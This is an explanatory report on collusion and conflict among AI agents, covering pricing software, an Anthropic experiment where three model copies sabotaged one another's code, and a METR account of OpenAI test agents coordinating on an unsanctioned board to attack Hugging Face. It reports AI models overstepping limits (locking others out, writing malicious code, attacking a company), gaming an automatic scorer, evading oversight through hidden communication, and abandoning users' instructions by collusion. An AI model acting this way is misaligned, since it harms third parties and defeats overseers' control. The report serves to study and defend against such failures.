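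The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, many of which began using adaptive pricing software in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which stations' margins rose after adoption by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% across all markets with competition. Weaker competition is a more plausible explanation than the software's better response to changes in demand, which would not obviously raise margins more where only two stations compete. Hammond and colleagues also cite evidence of algorithmic collusion over the most prominent product offers on the largest online marketplace in Belgium and the Netherlands.

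The German results show that pricing software can raise prices in a real market, but that software was not based on language models. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI for pricing. They also cite a study in which firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster. That study is weaker evidence than the German results, because firms with growing markups may be more likely to buy the software. The simulations could understate the problem, since freight agents on an exchange can usually send one another messages.

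### Three agents in one codebase

Agents can come into conflict even when each is following a reasonable instruction. Suppose a hospital's pharmacy and laboratory share a truck booking. The pharmacy's agent sets the temperature to 5 °C, and the laboratory's agent changes it to −20 °C. Each keeps finding its change undone. If neither knows about the other, both may conclude that someone is deliberately interfering with the booking.

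Anthropic tested a software version of this situation. It told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic observed each run for four hours and ran the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them deliberately. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another out, and wrote malicious code to keep their own versions running. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. Each countermeasure reinforced the misunderstanding because it looked like further proof of hostility.

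With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which Anthropic counted only if all three agents agreed to it. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Some runs with the Mythos models ended in a truce even though one agent had first locked the others out and only later restored their access.

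In many of the runs that ended well, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions. They apologised in notes attached to the code, removed the malicious programs and asked a person to decide. This suggests that agents should be able to identify one another and state their instructions before they act. A signed note reading "the laboratory has asked me to set this to −20 °C" would show the pharmacy's agent that it is dealing with a colleague that has different instructions. The signature would also prevent the disguises.

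But Anthropic did not test such notes, and they would not settle which temperature is right. The hospital still needs a rule about who decides the temperature, and its booking system should let only one agent change it at a time. Agents also shouldn't reveal everything, because a purchasing agent that told a carrier it could spend up to $1,000 would probably pay more than $195.

Agents can also settle a conflict in ways that go against their principals' interests. In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest to decide which programming language performed best. The agent that had been assigned Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions without their users' permission. The pharmacy's agent should therefore refer the dispute to the pharmacy before it agrees to anything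 other than 5 °C.

Training against one of these failures may cause another. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist manipulation by other agents, the model began to lie, threaten rivals and form cartels in a simulated vending-machine business. Anthropic later left this training out of Opus 4.8, and the behaviour disappeared. Training agents to cooperate is also risky, because they may cooperate with agents they should ignore.

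### How agents organised the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, describes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) how about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 joined the attack.

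This was collusion in Hammond and colleagues' broad sense, which includes unwanted cooperation between agents whose interests already align. Mistakes in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. Price cartels are fragile because their members are tempted to undercut one another, but these agents had no such temptation because they all wanted the automatic scorer to pass them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

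| Date in July | Activity on the board |
|---|---|
| 8, evening | One agent starts the main board; more than 50 others join within a few hours |
| 9 | An agent with the same task as the founder joins and goes on to become a main coordinator |
| 10 and 11 | Many more agents join as OpenAI launches new test runs |
| 11, afternoon | Most active agents take part in the attack, the subject of about 60% of messages and files |
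| 12 and 13 | Many runs end, and activity falls |

At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Agents with identical tasks then formed teams, and larger projects soon brought together dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks. The coordinator sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active. Recipients often passed on parts of their assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from the coordinator, either directly or through others.

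The agents also developed shared rules, using words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "owner" to control who did what. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Most of this would be good practice in a legitimate project. This coordination let the group reach results that METR says its members could not have achieved alone.

Platformer reports that METR's search found only three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a person, and none did. Anderson points out that some agents justified the attack by noting that their peers were already taking part. However, most agents on the board probably found it only because they were already looking for a way to cheat, and they were a small, unrepresentative minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. The messages therefore show how quickly these agents organised, but not how easily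 the board could have recruited an agent that was doing its job.

METR's account has gaps. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. Some messages were missing from the data. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without disclosure.

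### What registries and identity checks could have revealed

A public registry would have done little to prevent the attack. All the agents belonged to OpenAI, so a correct entry would have named a well-known operator. An identity check shows who runs an agent but not what it will do. The board was also outside any system that required registration, and the agents used names they chose themselves.

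The IDs that Chan and colleagues propose for individual running copies of an agent could have helped OpenAI trace the group. If software that the agents couldn't alter had attached these IDs to every message, they would have shown which agents were in contact and who had assigned work to whom. Signed requests could have shown Hugging Face that hundreds of visitors had the same operator, and whom to call. But agents acting without permission may not sign their requests, and many legitimate agents don't either.

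Monitoring would have been more useful than identity checks. Agents that are supposed to be isolated should exchange no messages, so ordinary code can raise an alarm at the first message without interpreting its content. According to Anderson, OpenAI had intentionally switched off monitoring for these tests. OpenAI also cleared the original board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again.
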